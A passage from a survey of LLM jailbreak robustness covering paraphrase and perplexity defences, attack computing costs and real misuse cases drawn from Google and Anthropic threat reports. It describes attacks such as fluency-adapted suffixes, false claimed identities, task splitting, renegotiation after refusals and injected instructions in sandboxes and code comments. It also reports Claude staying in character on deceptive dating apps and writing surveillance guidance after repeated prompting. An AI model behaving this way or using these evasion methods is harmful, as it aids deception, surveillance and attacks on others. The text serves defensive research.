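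|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76% | 90% | 46.8% |
| SmoothLLM, characters replaced | 0% | 46% | 56% | 48% | 56% | 18.7% |
| Paraphrased copies | 12% | 40% | 52% | 64% | 66% | 40.7% |
| Summarised copies | 4% | 28% | 28% | 38% | 46% | 29.1% |
| Rewrites chosen by the network | 2% | 20% | 26% | 34% | 42% | 44.2% |

The network gives the best combination of protection and usefulness in the table. Part of its advantage may come from training on other prompts from GCG, PAIR and the same test of harmless instructions.

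In the adaptive tests, PAIR's success rate fell only from 76 to 64 percent with paraphrased copies and to 72 percent with French translations. A faithful paraphrase of a harmful request is still harmful, and it keeps any fictional purpose that got the chatbot to answer the original. Summarising worked better, perhaps because it is less faithful. Ji and colleagues suggest that a summary can remove the fictional setting, but in their printed example, a story about mail fraud, the summary keeps both the setting and the request for steps.

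Rewriting doesn't always destroy a gibberish suffix. Ji and colleagues had Vicuna paraphrase 100 prompts ending in GCG suffixes and read the results. In 17 the suffix disappeared, and in the other 83 it became a readable instruction, such as a request for a cheerful tone or for an answer written as computer code. People shown an answer and two of these paraphrases picked the one from the answer's prompt 74 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, so some suffixes evidently mean something to the model.

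A rewriter that keeps the meaning can at best remove a prompt's odd features and give the chatbot a plain version of the request. The defence then works only if the chatbot refuses that version. Pratap and colleagues define a semantic jailbreak as a fluent prompt with no short passage whose removal would neutralise it, so a rewriter has nothing to remove. They list semantic smoothing among the defences whose assumptions failed in their audit.

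Learned rewriting avoids part of this problem by training a model to recover the original text instead of paraphrasing it. Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, built a rewriter called ATINTER to protect text classifiers. They ran TextFooler on a training set and saved every altered text, including the intermediate versions from each attack. They then trained a language model to turn altered texts back into the originals and leave unaltered texts alone. On single-sentence film reviews, ATINTER raised accuracy under attack by more than four points over the best earlier defence. It lowered accuracy on unaltered text by 0.5 points, compared with 2.5 for that defence. Without further training, it also improved a news classifier's accuracy under attack by more than ten points.

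ATINTER was trained to undo word swaps, so it needs an original text to restore. If someone words a harmful request politely from the start, there is no swap to undo.

### Measuring robustness across rewrites

In recent tests, researchers send each request in several forms and check whether any form gets a harmful answer. For *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Zhou, Yao and colleagues wrote 370 harmful requests in five forms each and sent the same prompts to five models from 2024 and 2025. The table shows the share of requests that received a harmful answer for each of two of these models.

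| Form of the request | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original English | 7.6% | 14.9% |
| Paraphrase | 7.3% | 14.3% |
| Chinese | 13.5% | 7.8% |
| English mixed with Chinese | 7.3% | 6.5% |
| Hypothetical question | 8.4% | 7.3% |
| At least one of the five | 16.8% | 27.8% |

No form was the most dangerous for every model, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro the original wording had the highest rate of unsafe responses. But different requests got unsafe responses in different forms, so testing only the original would have missed nearly half of the requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in some form. Chance doesn't explain the gap, because when Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording five times to each of two models, no request that got a safe response the first time got an unsafe one later.

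Models were also inconsistent on harmless prompts. Of those that a model answered in the original form, it refused between 6 and 18 percent in another form. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) describes ParaGuard, a dataset aimed at this problem, with 2,000 harmless prompts and five paraphrases of each. Some of the paraphrases soften or harden keywords, which may sometimes change the apparent request.

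The last row of the table is only a lower bound on the worst case, because a sixth form might succeed where five failed. Three of the four rewrites came from the same Chinese translation software, so they are less varied than they look. Claude, a language model, judged whether each rewrite kept the harmful intent. A person checked a sample of Claude's judgements of the models' answers, but not its judgements of the rewrites. Leaving out the rewrites that Claude considered unfaithful lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's total only from 27.8 to 25.9 percent.

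*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) studies guard models, which judge whether a chatbot's answer is safe. Its method is more circular, because one small language model wrote the original answers, paraphrased them and decided which paraphrases were faithful. In the paper's opening example, one guard model gave a safety score of 0.98 to "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" and 0.41 to "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations". The two answers have a similar purpose, but the second adds a claim that the conversation is unsafe.

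Pinneri and Louizos counted an answer as unstable if any of its paraphrases changed the guard model's verdict. For the larger version of Llama Guard 3, 50 percent of the answers it classified as unsafe with high confidence were unstable, compared with 83 percent of those it classified with low confidence and 0.25 percent of those it classified as safe with high confidence. They then trained each guard model to give all the paraphrases of an answer similar scores. This lowered Llama Guard's average across the three groups from 44.5 to 24.7 percent, though the average weights the groups equally regardless of their size.

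Using the mean score as the training target often led to even fewer verdict changes, partly because the models drifted towards labelling everything safe. Pinneri and Louizos therefore chose a more cautious target, which also improved Llama Guard's accuracy on a standard test by about two points. In styles outside the training data, such as legal jargon and pirate talk, verdict changes fell from 58 to 37 percent for answers confidently rated unsafe but rose from 6.5 to 10 percent for those confidently rated safe.

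### Guarantees for average and worst-case rewrites

Certificates that come close to covering paraphrases mostly concern the average rewrite. *Lumos* (2025) certifies statements such as "at least 99 percent of prompts from this distribution get a safe answer". It draws prompts at random, counts the safe answers and calculates a confidence interval. If all of 1,000 sampled prompts got safe answers, the method would give 95 percent confidence that at least 99.6 percent of prompts in the distribution get one. This is useful for assessing ordinary use, but an attacker can choose prompts deliberately. The figure also depends on the program that generates the rewrites.

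Other recent guarantees have similar limits. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) bound how far a model's internal outputs are likely to move under random changes. Their tests used typos, markup and changes of prompt format, not full rewording. Maloyan defines robustness as the expected probability that a decision survives a small change, which is again an average. Maloyan also proves a bound on vulnerability, but only for localised attacks.

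*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) takes a fixed list of paraphrases and certifies an answer if the pipeline gives that answer for enough of them. In its pilot, GPT-5 wrote 25 paraphrases for each of 209 questions, and a panel of three other models checked them. The certificate is exact for the listed paraphrases, whatever their distribution, but it doesn't cover any paraphrase outside the list.

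*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) gives a worst-case guarantee for a method it calls Certified Semantic Smoothing. Despite the name, the proof covers only replacing up to a fixed number of tokens in a text of fixed length, and it assumes that the attacker can't change tokens classed as structural. This is a Hamming ball, and a paraphrase with one extra word falls outside it. To prove anything about the worst paraphrase, a researcher needs either a computable test of meaning or a larger set that provably contains every paraphrase. The available tests of meaning are models that can be fooled, and any larger set would also have to contain texts of every length.

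## Limits on fluency and computing cost

A limit on distance from an original text doesn't apply when an attacker writes a harmful request from scratch. Two other limits can still apply, one on how far the prompt may differ from text that people really write and one on how much computing the attacker may use to find it.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, argued for limiting the attacker's computation. Like Kumar and colleagues, they saw little reason for an attacker to hide changes to a prompt, and they noted that chatbots accept such long prompts that length hardly restricts an attacker. They considered a limit on computation more realistic because GCG, the standard suffix attack, needed 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on image classifiers. They also tested a filter that blocks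 text to which a language model assigns low probability.

### Perplexity

Such filters measure perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text badly. The model reads the tokens in order and gives each one a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text x of t tokens,

**PPL(x) = exp( −(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ), summed over every i from 1 to t.**

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a text the probabilities 1/10, 1/2, 1/5 and 1/100. Their product is 1/10,000, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 10,000, which is 10. On average, the model was as unsure as if choosing among ten equally likely tokens. If the last token had probability one in 100 million instead, the perplexity would be about 316.

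With a threshold T, the set of allowed prompts is

**B = { x′ : PPL(x′) ≤ T }.**

This set, unlike the earlier ones, doesn't depend on a starting text x. It can include both "Skip the film and buy the soundtrack" and "Buy the soundtrack and skip the film", as well as a role-play frame of any length.

Prompts in the set need not preserve the original meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives the perplexity of three sentences under GPT-2, a 2019 language model. "This film is good" scores 136.60, "This film is bad" scores 237.38, and "This film is goodd" scores 1,044.97. A threshold of 1,000 would allow the sentence with the opposite meaning and block the typo. A robustness claim over this set can therefore only be that no prompt in it gets a harmful answer.

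### Why the first filters worked

GCG's search doesn't reward readable text. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GCG to make 1,407 prompts from 67 harmful requests. Nearly 90 percent of them had a perplexity above 1,000 under GPT-2. The rest were above 200, except for some that still ended in GCG's starting string of exclamation marks and didn't work as attacks.

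Many ordinary prompts also had high perplexity, some of them ten times higher than the attacks. These prompts were often very short, or contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on both perplexity and length, because prompts with an attack suffix are rarely short. In their test it caught 355 of 359 successful suffix attacks with no false alarms, but it missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks.

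A perplexity filter can also miss a short stretch of gibberish in a long prompt. Suppose a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 100,000 and the 20-token request before it has a perplexity of 50. Together they have a perplexity of about 2,236. If the attacker adds 100 tokens as predictable as the request, the perplexity falls to about 148, below a threshold of 1,000. For this reason, Jain and colleagues also measured perplexity in windows of ten tokens and blocked the prompt if any window exceeded the threshold.

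Both of their filters caught nearly all of GCG's suffixes on five models. They then gave GCG a second goal, replacing its usual loss with

**(1 − α) × loss for the harmful answer + α × loss for perplexity.**

With α at 0.1, the suffixes almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about a fifth passed the windowed one. With a higher α, the suffixes stopped working as jailbreaks. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the success rate from 32 to 52 percent and the share that passed a ten-token window from 17 to 32 percent. Jain and colleagues concluded that the search methods of 2023 could not easily find suffixes that both jailbroke the model and passed the filter, and warned that this might change. The filters also flagged 6 percent of ordinary instructions when scoring whole prompts and 9 percent when scoring windows. Jain and colleagues considered these rates too high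 for a filter that rejects whatever it flags.

### Attacks that learned to be fluent

*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) set a perplexity filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any natural test prompt. This perfectly separated ordinary adversarial suffixes from natural prompts. Suffixes adapted to the filter had much lower perplexity than the natural prompts, so any threshold low enough to block them would also have blocked ordinary use.

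*Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) reports suffixes with a median perplexity of 23, between a thousand and ten thousand times lower than GCG's. A perplexity filter set at 1,000 did not stop them. Checking the chatbot's answers with Llama Guard worked much better, cutting the success rate from 76.9 to 17.5 percent over eight tries. *NeuronFuzz* (2026) describes an attack that changes a few sensitive tokens in a template. A GPT-2 filter lowered this attack's success rate by only 2 to 8 points across five models.

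*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found the same split in prompt injection when it tested a perplexity filter on emails that an assistant retrieves. The filter worked extremely well against Beam Search, an attack that produces gibberish, and poorly against Actor Critic, which produces readable instructions.

### A threat model built on word pairs

If strong attacks must pass a fluency filter, researchers can make the filter part of the rules and compare all attacks under it. Boreiko and colleagues (2024) did this in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. They measured perplexity with an n-gram model instead of a large language model, because scores from different large language models aren't comparable and it is hard to explain why one assigns a text low probability. *LatentBreak* (2025) gives another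 reason for caution. It tested the chatbot under attack as its own filter and found that perplexity rises much less for some models than for others over the adversarial part of a prompt.

Boreiko and colleagues used an n-gram model, which predicts each token from the few tokens before it by counting how often they occur together. Theirs is a bigram model, so it looks at only one previous token. In its simplest form, the probability of token w after token v is

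**p(w | v) = (times v is followed by w) / (times v occurs).**

The fluency score is based on counts of token pairs in a trillion tokens of text. Anyone can look up a rejected pair to see how rare it is, and the score doesn't depend on which language model is under attack.

The filter calculates perplexity in windows of eight tokens and rejects a prompt if any window scores above 38,276, a threshold that admits 99.9 percent of real text. This threshold is lenient, because guessing each token at random from the model's vocabulary of 32,000 would give a perplexity of 32,000. The filter therefore rejects a prompt only if the pair counts predict one of its windows worse than random guessing would.

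To see how much room this leaves, suppose a common pair of tokens has a probability of one in 100 and a very rare pair one in a billion. Suppose also that a window contains eight pairs, each made up of a token and the one before it.

| Very rare pairs in the window | Perplexity | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Yes |
| 1 | 750 | Yes |
| 2 | 5,623 | Yes |
| 3 | 42,170 | No |

An attacker can use two very rare pairs in every eight tokens, as long as the surrounding pairs are common. A bigram model also doesn't measure whether a sentence makes sense, because it scores only two tokens at a time.

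The second part of the threat model is the number of computing operations an attack uses. Boreiko and colleagues report this number for each attack but don't set a maximum, and they count a ready-made prompt as using zero operations.

They then adapted well-known attacks to search only for prompts that pass the filter. Without adaptation, GCG almost never succeeded under these rules. The adapted attacks succeeded, though less often against modern safety-trained models than earlier papers had suggested. Attacks that search token by token, such as GCG, clearly outperformed attacks in which a language model writes the prompt, such as PAIR. This contradicted a common impression, since language models write fluent text by default and a fluency rule might be expected to favour PAIR. The successful attacks relied on rare pairs, including some that never occur in the trillion tokens and others found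 mainly in computer code or Reddit posts.

The ranking depends on which attacks it includes. The language model that wrote the prompts was Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) found that an attacking model's average success rate rises linearly with its score on a general knowledge test, so a newer attacker would probably have done better. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) had four reasoning models hold conversations with nine target models and reported an overall success rate of 97.14 percent on 70 harmful requests. That equals 68 of the 70, so the figure probably counts a request as broken if any pairing of attacker and target succeeded. The conversations also ran over several turns, which makes them hard to compare with single prompts.

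PRS, one of the token-by-token attacks, searches for a suffix to add to a handwritten template. Its success therefore doesn't come from the search alone, and the accounting rule didn't count the template.

### What an attack costs

Papers usually limit attackers by the number of attempts, but one attempt can take far more computation than another. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) measured the computation used to attack Llama 3.1 8B. One step of GCG took 330 trillion operations, one step of PAIR took 97 trillion, and generating another 256-token answer took 3.8 trillion. With the computation needed for one GCG step, an attacker could collect about 87 more answers to a prompt in the hope that one is harmful.

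*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of accounting to compare three attacks. It reports the average computation used per request by the time half of the requests had received a harmful answer. The table shows this average, in trillions of operations, for three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5. The template attack picks at random from eight ready-made ways to disguise a request.

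| Model size | Templates | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| 3 billion | 13.4 | 33.9 | 173.7 |
| 7 billion | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |

GCG needed 20 times as much computing on the largest model as on the smallest, while templates needed less than three times as much. An attacker who pays for computing would choose templates against all of these models. PAIR also succeeded more often than GCG on the largest model, on 97 percent of requests compared with 73 percent after ten steps. This doesn't contradict the ranking by Boreiko and colleagues, because these attacks faced no fluency filter and GCG normally runs for 500 steps.

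A defence can increase the computation one attack needs while reducing it for another. PAIR needed 31.3 trillion operations against the original Qwen3-4B and 44.8 trillion against a version with extra safety training. GCG failed to reach half of the requests on the original within ten steps, but reached half on the version with extra training using 189 trillion operations. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training used attacks in natural language, which GCG's suffixes don't resemble. They didn't test attacks adapted to a particular defence, so the computation an attacker needs could be lower than they measured.

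Searching for suffixes also takes little computing. Alon and Kamfonas made suffixes for their 67 requests in 50 hours on one data-centre processor, or about 45 minutes each. Searching on a smaller model takes even less, but when Ehghaghi and colleagues moved suffixes from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to Qwen3-8B, only 15 percent of the requests succeeded, and putting more computing into the search hardly helped.

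### What the two limits cover

A fluency limit covers much more of what a chatbot's users might send than any edit budget does. It allows rewording, added paragraphs and fictional settings, and it doesn't require a synonym list or a measure of meaning.

As a defence, a perplexity limit does not stop readable jailbreaks, because people who write them meet the limit without trying. The perplexity filter in the audit by Pratap and colleagues flagged none of its 3,000 records. Repeating a word can also lower perplexity, since repetition is easy to predict. The prompts that still ended in GCG's exclamation marks scored below 18, so the ROCKET attack's 180 copies of a friendly word might well lower the perplexity of an abusive tweet.

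The limit also excludes text that honest people send. A threshold that admits 99.9 percent of ordinary prompts would block a thousand in every million. Those prompts wouldn't be a random sample, because pairs of tokens that are common in one language may be almost absent from a collection that is mostly in another, and the bigram filter does block some languages. If a chatbot answers requests in one of those languages, attackers can write in it too. A test under this threat model leaves out their attacks, even though the company can't block the language without losing users.

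Unlike all the perturbation sets discussed so far, a computing limit restricts the search for a prompt, not the prompt itself. If someone spends a month finding a harmful prompt, others can copy it without repeating the search. Jain and colleagues asked whether anyone could prove a minimum amount of computation needed to attack a given defence, much as cryptographers estimate the work needed to break a code. Such a proof would have to cover every search method, and it still would not apply to an attacker who starts with a prompt that someone else has found.

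## How people misusing chatbots change their prompts

Researchers usually test a chatbot by altering a harmful request according to some rule. Companies that run chatbots can sometimes see what real attackers do, because they investigate suspicious accounts and read the prompts. Google and Anthropic publish case studies from these investigations. After a refusal, the users in these case studies tend to change who they claim to be, break the job into smaller ones or ask for something slightly milder. They rarely edit the refused request word by word.

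### Claiming to be someone else

The clearest example comes from Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025). A user linked to China asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, to find weaknesses in a system that someone had already broken into, and Gemini declined. The user then claimed to be in a capture-the-flag competition, where people practise hacking as a game, and Gemini gave information that could help exploit the system. According to Google, the user kept up this story for several weeks while asking for help with phishing, break-ins and web shells (scripts that let an attacker control a web server remotely). An Iranian state-sponsored group also met refusals and posed as a student finishing a university project, or at other times as the author of a cybersecurity paper.

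Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported two similar cases in 2026. The February issue describes how APT31, a Chinese group, claimed to be a security researcher trying out a new tool while having Gemini analyse ways to attack specific targets in the United States. In the May issue, UNC2814 gave the false role to the model instead, telling it to act as a senior security auditor while the group looked for flaws in routers and other devices.

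A user can claim a false identity with a small edit. Google quotes two of the remarks the first user opened prompts with, and the shorter is seven words long. If the rest of the prompt stayed the same, adding that remark would insert a single block, well within erase-and-check's 20-token budgets but just over CERT-ED's six-edit ceiling at a deletion rate of 90 percent.

Google points out that the same prompts would be harmless from a real competitor, so a guarantee that covered this edit would still be hard to use. Validity normally fails when two different texts in B(x) need different answers, but here the same text needs different answers depending on who sends it. A filter whose only input is the text can't be right about both senders, whatever perturbation set its designers choose.

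### Splitting a task into harmless pieces

The operators of an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 used a false identity and divided the attack into tasks that looked innocent individually. According to Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, the operators connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to ordinary security-testing tools so that it could carry out the steps and choose the next ones itself. The campaign used 30 techniques from a standard catalogue of cyberattacks, about as many as dozens of users rated as medium risk. But Guru and colleagues gave the campaign the maximum risk score of 100, mainly because of how its software chained the steps together.

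Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes an Iranian user who was building spying software and fake login pages aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of the user's openly malicious requests. Its safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the project into ordinary web-development jobs and spread them over smaller, later sessions. Because the user and the project were the same, the direct and divided requests can be roughly compared, but Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the smaller jobs, so the size of the difference is unknown.

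A group in Yemen used the same method to write guidance software for rockets. It hid the software's purpose and divided the work so that no single session revealed it. Anthropic blocked many of the requests but not all. In a third case, a Russian buyer used Claude to obtain goods despite European export controls. The buyer asked for help with price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches, as any office might.

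Splitting a task doesn't fit the usual form of a robustness claim, which concerns altered versions of one text x. The attacker instead sends a series of texts x₁, x₂, …, xₙ and combines the answers. None of these texts needs to resemble x, and the right response to each may be to help. A defender could add them to B(x) and require the model to refuse them, but the model would then also refuse to help honest developers build login pages.

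A better claim would cover everything one person asks for over time rather than a single prompt, but the defender would then need to know which requests come from the same person. The Iranian user worked through free accounts in 16 separate organisations, each with a single operator, so even a filter applied to an account's entire history might have covered only part of the project.

### Asking again after a refusal

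When a chatbot objects or refuses, some users change the wording of their request but keep its purpose. Anthropic reported two such cases. In the Central African Republic, someone running a Russian propaganda operation used Claude to score radio staff on their articles. When Claude objected that the scoring gave weight to politics, the user renamed that part in neutral terms and kept it. The company behind an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia responded to refusals by agreeing on milder wording with Claude and continuing to build the same thing.

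The neutral name is close to a paraphrase, but it omits the information that made Claude object. The renamed request is therefore outside the paraphrase set, though answering it still gives the user what they want.

Repeated requests can also get past a refusal without any clear change of subject. In a case from China, Claude refused to produce a weekly report for "stability maintenance", the state's term for suppressing dissent. Anthropic found that after further prompting, Claude wrote guidance that named ten private citizens for the authorities to "control", with measures such as monitoring their movements.

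Other users lowered their goals after a refusal. In the propaganda operation, a user asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the user switched to claims attributed to anonymous sources. A benchmark that checks for one fixed harmful answer would count this as a successful refusal. That is correct as far as the named people are concerned, but the user still got usable propaganda. Most laboratory tests fix the attacker's goal in advance, so they don't measure what an attacker can get by lowering it slightly.

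A multi-turn attacker also learns from each answer. A certificate already allows for this within B(x), but a test on a fixed list of prompts does not.

The most systematic search in these reports was for ways to make Claude reveal the reasoning it writes before answering. Some AI companies train their own models on another model's answers, and this reasoning is especially valuable for that. Anthropic describes one laboratory that sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract its reasoning. Most failed, and the laboratory used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. The 12,000 requests are about a twentieth of the model runs in one default GCG search, but a GCG user can run an open model privately as often as they like, whereas this laboratory had to send every attempt to Anthropic.

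Another organisation asked Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into various languages, which changes the language of the answer rather than the request. The case studies contain many conversations in Chinese and Persian, but most of the users seem to have been writing in their own language, not disguising their requests. A safety test only in English would still miss those requests.

Some users saved their prompts for reuse. A local state security bureau in China wrote a manual for its staff that included a prompt telling Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state. The operator of another campaign reused one file of instructions across hundreds of sessions. A limit on computing would miss most of this activity.

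### Requests that need no disguise

In many cases the harmful purpose never appears in the prompt. HONESTCUE, malware that Google first observed in September 2025, sends Gemini a fixed request for code, then uses that code to download and run more malware. Google considers it unlikely that anyone would find the request malicious without knowing where it came from.

A Chinese company used Claude to run the characters on a network of more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these characters talking to at least 25,000 people. The instructions to Claude looked like an ordinary role-play service's, and no single exchange revealed that the customers were paying to talk to a machine. In a few sampled cases, Claude mentioned the harm in its reasoning, for instance when a customer described a serious illness, but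 stayed in character.

Like the spammer in Gilmer and colleagues' "test set attack", these users send unaltered text. Unlike the spam filter, though, the chatbot may not have made a mistake about the text. Google reports that attackers most often use language models the way everyone else does, to look things up and solve technical problems. Robustness to altered prompts can't prevent this misuse, because the attacker hasn't altered the prompt.

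In two cases, researchers used Claude to redesign toxins and venoms. Both projects had stated medical aims, and both produced knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic's biology filter let most of the work through, as intended, because it targets known weapons. Anthropic argues that a filter can't reliably identify a user's intent in such technical work, and that the safest way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is to limit them to approved users. This protection relies on information about the person, which no set of texts contains.

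Some users kept the same prompt and switched models. One platform for virologists automatically sent a competitor's more permissive model the requests that Claude would refuse. Its developer tested this feature with forbidden prompts and counted a test as failed if the prompt reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, which the developer had described as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. In another case, a researcher planning experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weaker models because the filters on its stronger ones block such work. The filters did limit how much help the researcher received, but a robustness claim about one model doesn't cover what an attacker can get from other available models.

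### Instructions planted where a model will read them

All the users so far wrote the whole prompt, so their attacks are jailbreaks rather than prompt injections, in which an attacker plants instructions in someone else's material. The companies don't always separate the two, and Google calls the false role given to Gemini "a simple form of prompt injection". The distinction matters for choosing a perturbation set because an attacker who uses prompt injection controls only part of what the model reads.

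A Russian-speaking criminal group put malicious instructions into the sandbox (a closed-off testing environment) where a company that sells AI services automatically evaluated AI systems, and got the sandbox's passwords and access keys. According to Anthropic, the group then used similar techniques to attack roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, making small adjustments for each. The group hoped to get access to an unreleased version of Claude but never did.

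Other attackers write text to mislead the programs that inspect software. FRUITSHELL, malware that Google had seen in real operations by late 2025, contains ready-made prompts meant to get it past security systems that use language models. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, describes later examples from the group UNC6780. The group put text in code comments, which don't affect how the program runs, to make AI scanners fail or skip the malicious part. It also planted configuration files that led programmers' AI assistants to run its scripts.

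These attackers differ in how much they need to avoid notice. A programmer who opens one of those files may see the strange comment and delete it, so UNC6780 has some reason to hide its text or make it look normal. Text aimed at an automated sandbox may have no human reader. Such attackers may also get no reply from the model, and then they can't negotiate after a refusal as a chatbot's user can. They can instead try the same text on many targets, as the criminal group did.

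An injected prompt has the same form as prompts in the insertion set from the section on added text, P₁ + α + P₂, where the attacker controls the block α but can't change P₁ or P₂. But P is now someone's innocent task, so erase-and-check has no harmful request to find. The defender instead needs a guarantee that, for every permitted α, the assistant will take the same actions as it would if the block contained only harmless material. The budget would also have to be much larger than 20 tokens, since a planted file or comment can be as long as the software allows.

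### Whose prompts end up in the evidence

The largest sample comes from Guru and colleagues, who studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They recorded 13,873 actions and classified them by the stage and technique of the cyberattack. Of the users, 69 percent got help with developing tools such as malware, and 6.5 percent got help with moving from one computer to another inside a victim's network. The categories don't cover how users worded their prompts, so the figures can't show what share of users gave a false identity or split up a task.

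The sample also isn't random. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably favours long, active projects over single attempts. The September 2026 report is even more selective, as Anthropic calls its cases the most notable and novel it has found and says they aren't typical. Anthropic finds its cases through detection software, its enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page. All four may miss someone whose requests look entirely ordinary. Someone who pastes in a well-known jailbreak, gets a refusal and gives up is also unlikely to become a case study.

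Google has the same difficulty and focuses on hackers, many of whom work for governments. They can plausibly claim to be security researchers or students, because real researchers ask many of the same questions. People seeking help with other crimes may not have such a good excuse, so they could be less likely to claim false identities.

Collections of jailbreaks shared online have a different bias, because they contain only what people were willing to publish. This should favour prompts that are entertaining or work for many requests. A criminal with a reliable method has a reason to keep it private or sell it. Google describes Xanthorox, an underground service advertised as running its own model that actually relies on jailbroken commercial ones. Its customers may never see the jailbreak prompts.

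Public red-teaming contests, in which people compete to break a model, have a known number of entrants and attempts, so they can give success rates that the case studies lack. But the entrants are volunteers working on goals the organisers chose. They may win a prize for a new trick, while a criminal is usually better off repeating an old one. So although contests are good evidence of which attacks can work, they are weak evidence of what attackers usually do.

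None of the cases above involves a gibberish suffix or deliberately misspelt words in a prompt. People may prefer methods that take little effort, such as claiming a false identity, which takes one sentence. Alternatively, filters may stop gibberish or misspelt prompts early, or the companies may not consider them worth describing. The case studies show that real attackers use false identities, divided tasks and renegotiated requests, but not how often they use each one.

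The November issue of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers as moving beyond basic prompting to systems in which several AI agents work on their own. Software may write most of the prompts in such a system, and it can divide a task into pieces without extra effort from the attacker.

### The manipulations against each set

The table shows whether each perturbation set from the earlier sections contains each of seven kinds of manipulation. Each manipulation starts from a plainly worded harmful request. "Over budget" means the set allows this kind of change but not this much of it, assuming limits of six word edits and 20 added tokens. For the fluency limit, the budget is the perplexity threshold. Shifted word vectors and listed synonyms share a column because neither set contains any of the seven manipulations.

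Only short false identities, optimised strings and a few misspellings fit within a budget for which certificates exist. Of these, only false identities appear in the case studies above. The fluency limit covers most of the table, but it has no certificate.

| Manipulation | Shifted vectors, listed synonyms | Edit distance | Added text | Paraphrase | Fluency limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False identity | Outside: adds words | Over budget: seven words or more | Inside if the claim is short and the request stays intact | Outside: adds a claim about the user | Inside: ordinary prose |
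| Fictional framing | Outside: adds words | Over budget: often hundreds of words | Over budget if the request stays intact, otherwise outside | Outside: asks for a story | Inside: ordinary prose |
| Splitting a task | Outside: several texts replace one | Outside: several texts replace one | Outside: no piece contains the request | Outside: no piece has the full meaning | Inside: each piece is ordinary prose |
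| Multi-turn steering | Outside: adds whole messages | Over budget, if the conversation counts as one text | Over budget if one message contains the request, otherwise outside | Outside: the messages ask for different things | Inside: ordinary prose |
| Disguised spelling | Outside: a misspelling is neither a listed synonym nor a small shift | Inside for up to six misspelt words | Outside: alters the request's own words | Inside: a reader can recover the meaning | Over budget if many words are misspelt |
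| Translation | Outside: foreign words are not on the lists | Over budget: nearly every word changes | Outside: the original words are gone | Inside: the meaning stays the same | Inside, except for languages the filter blocks |
| Optimised string | Outside: adds tokens | Over budget: usually more than six added words | Inside for up to 20 tokens | Inside for a human reader, who sees only added nonsense | Over budget for ordinary GCG, inside for strings adapted to the filter |

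## Why published robustness claims failed

When an attack breaks a model that a paper called robust, there are usually three possible explanations. The paper's tests may have searched the permitted changes too weakly and missed successful attacks. The attacker may have used changes outside the permitted set. Or the claim may rest on a proof that is still correct but doesn't apply to the text the attacker sent.

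HotFlip missed harmful typos that an exhaustive search found, BAE used words outside the synonym lists, and robustness certificates for word replacements didn't cover insertions.

### Telling the causes apart

Suppose a text x′ has broken a model that was supposed to be robust. Three questions settle most cases:

1. Is the model's answer to x′ really wrong? If the edit changed the correct answer, the fault is in the test's validity and not in the model.
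2. Is x′ in the set B(x) that the claim covers?
3. Does the claim rest on tests or on a proof?

| | Claim based on tests | Claim based on a proof |
|---|---|---|
| x′ is in the set | The search was too weak | The proof or its implementation has an error |
| x′ is outside the set | The attacker used changes the claim left out | The proof is true but doesn't apply |

Some proofs also rely on an assumption about the attack, such as SmoothLLM's assumption that adversarial suffixes are fragile. This narrows the set of texts the proof covers, so the guarantee doesn't apply to a text that violates the assumption.

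The second question is harder to answer when a paper doesn't define a set of allowed edits, and papers on chatbots often don't. In that case, a reasonable choice is whatever the attacker could write in the setting the paper describes. For prompt injection, that means any text that fits in the part of the data the attacker controls. A list of test prompts is only a sample from that set. If a defence stops everything on the list but fails against a new injection in the same place, the claim failed because the search was too weak, not because of the set.

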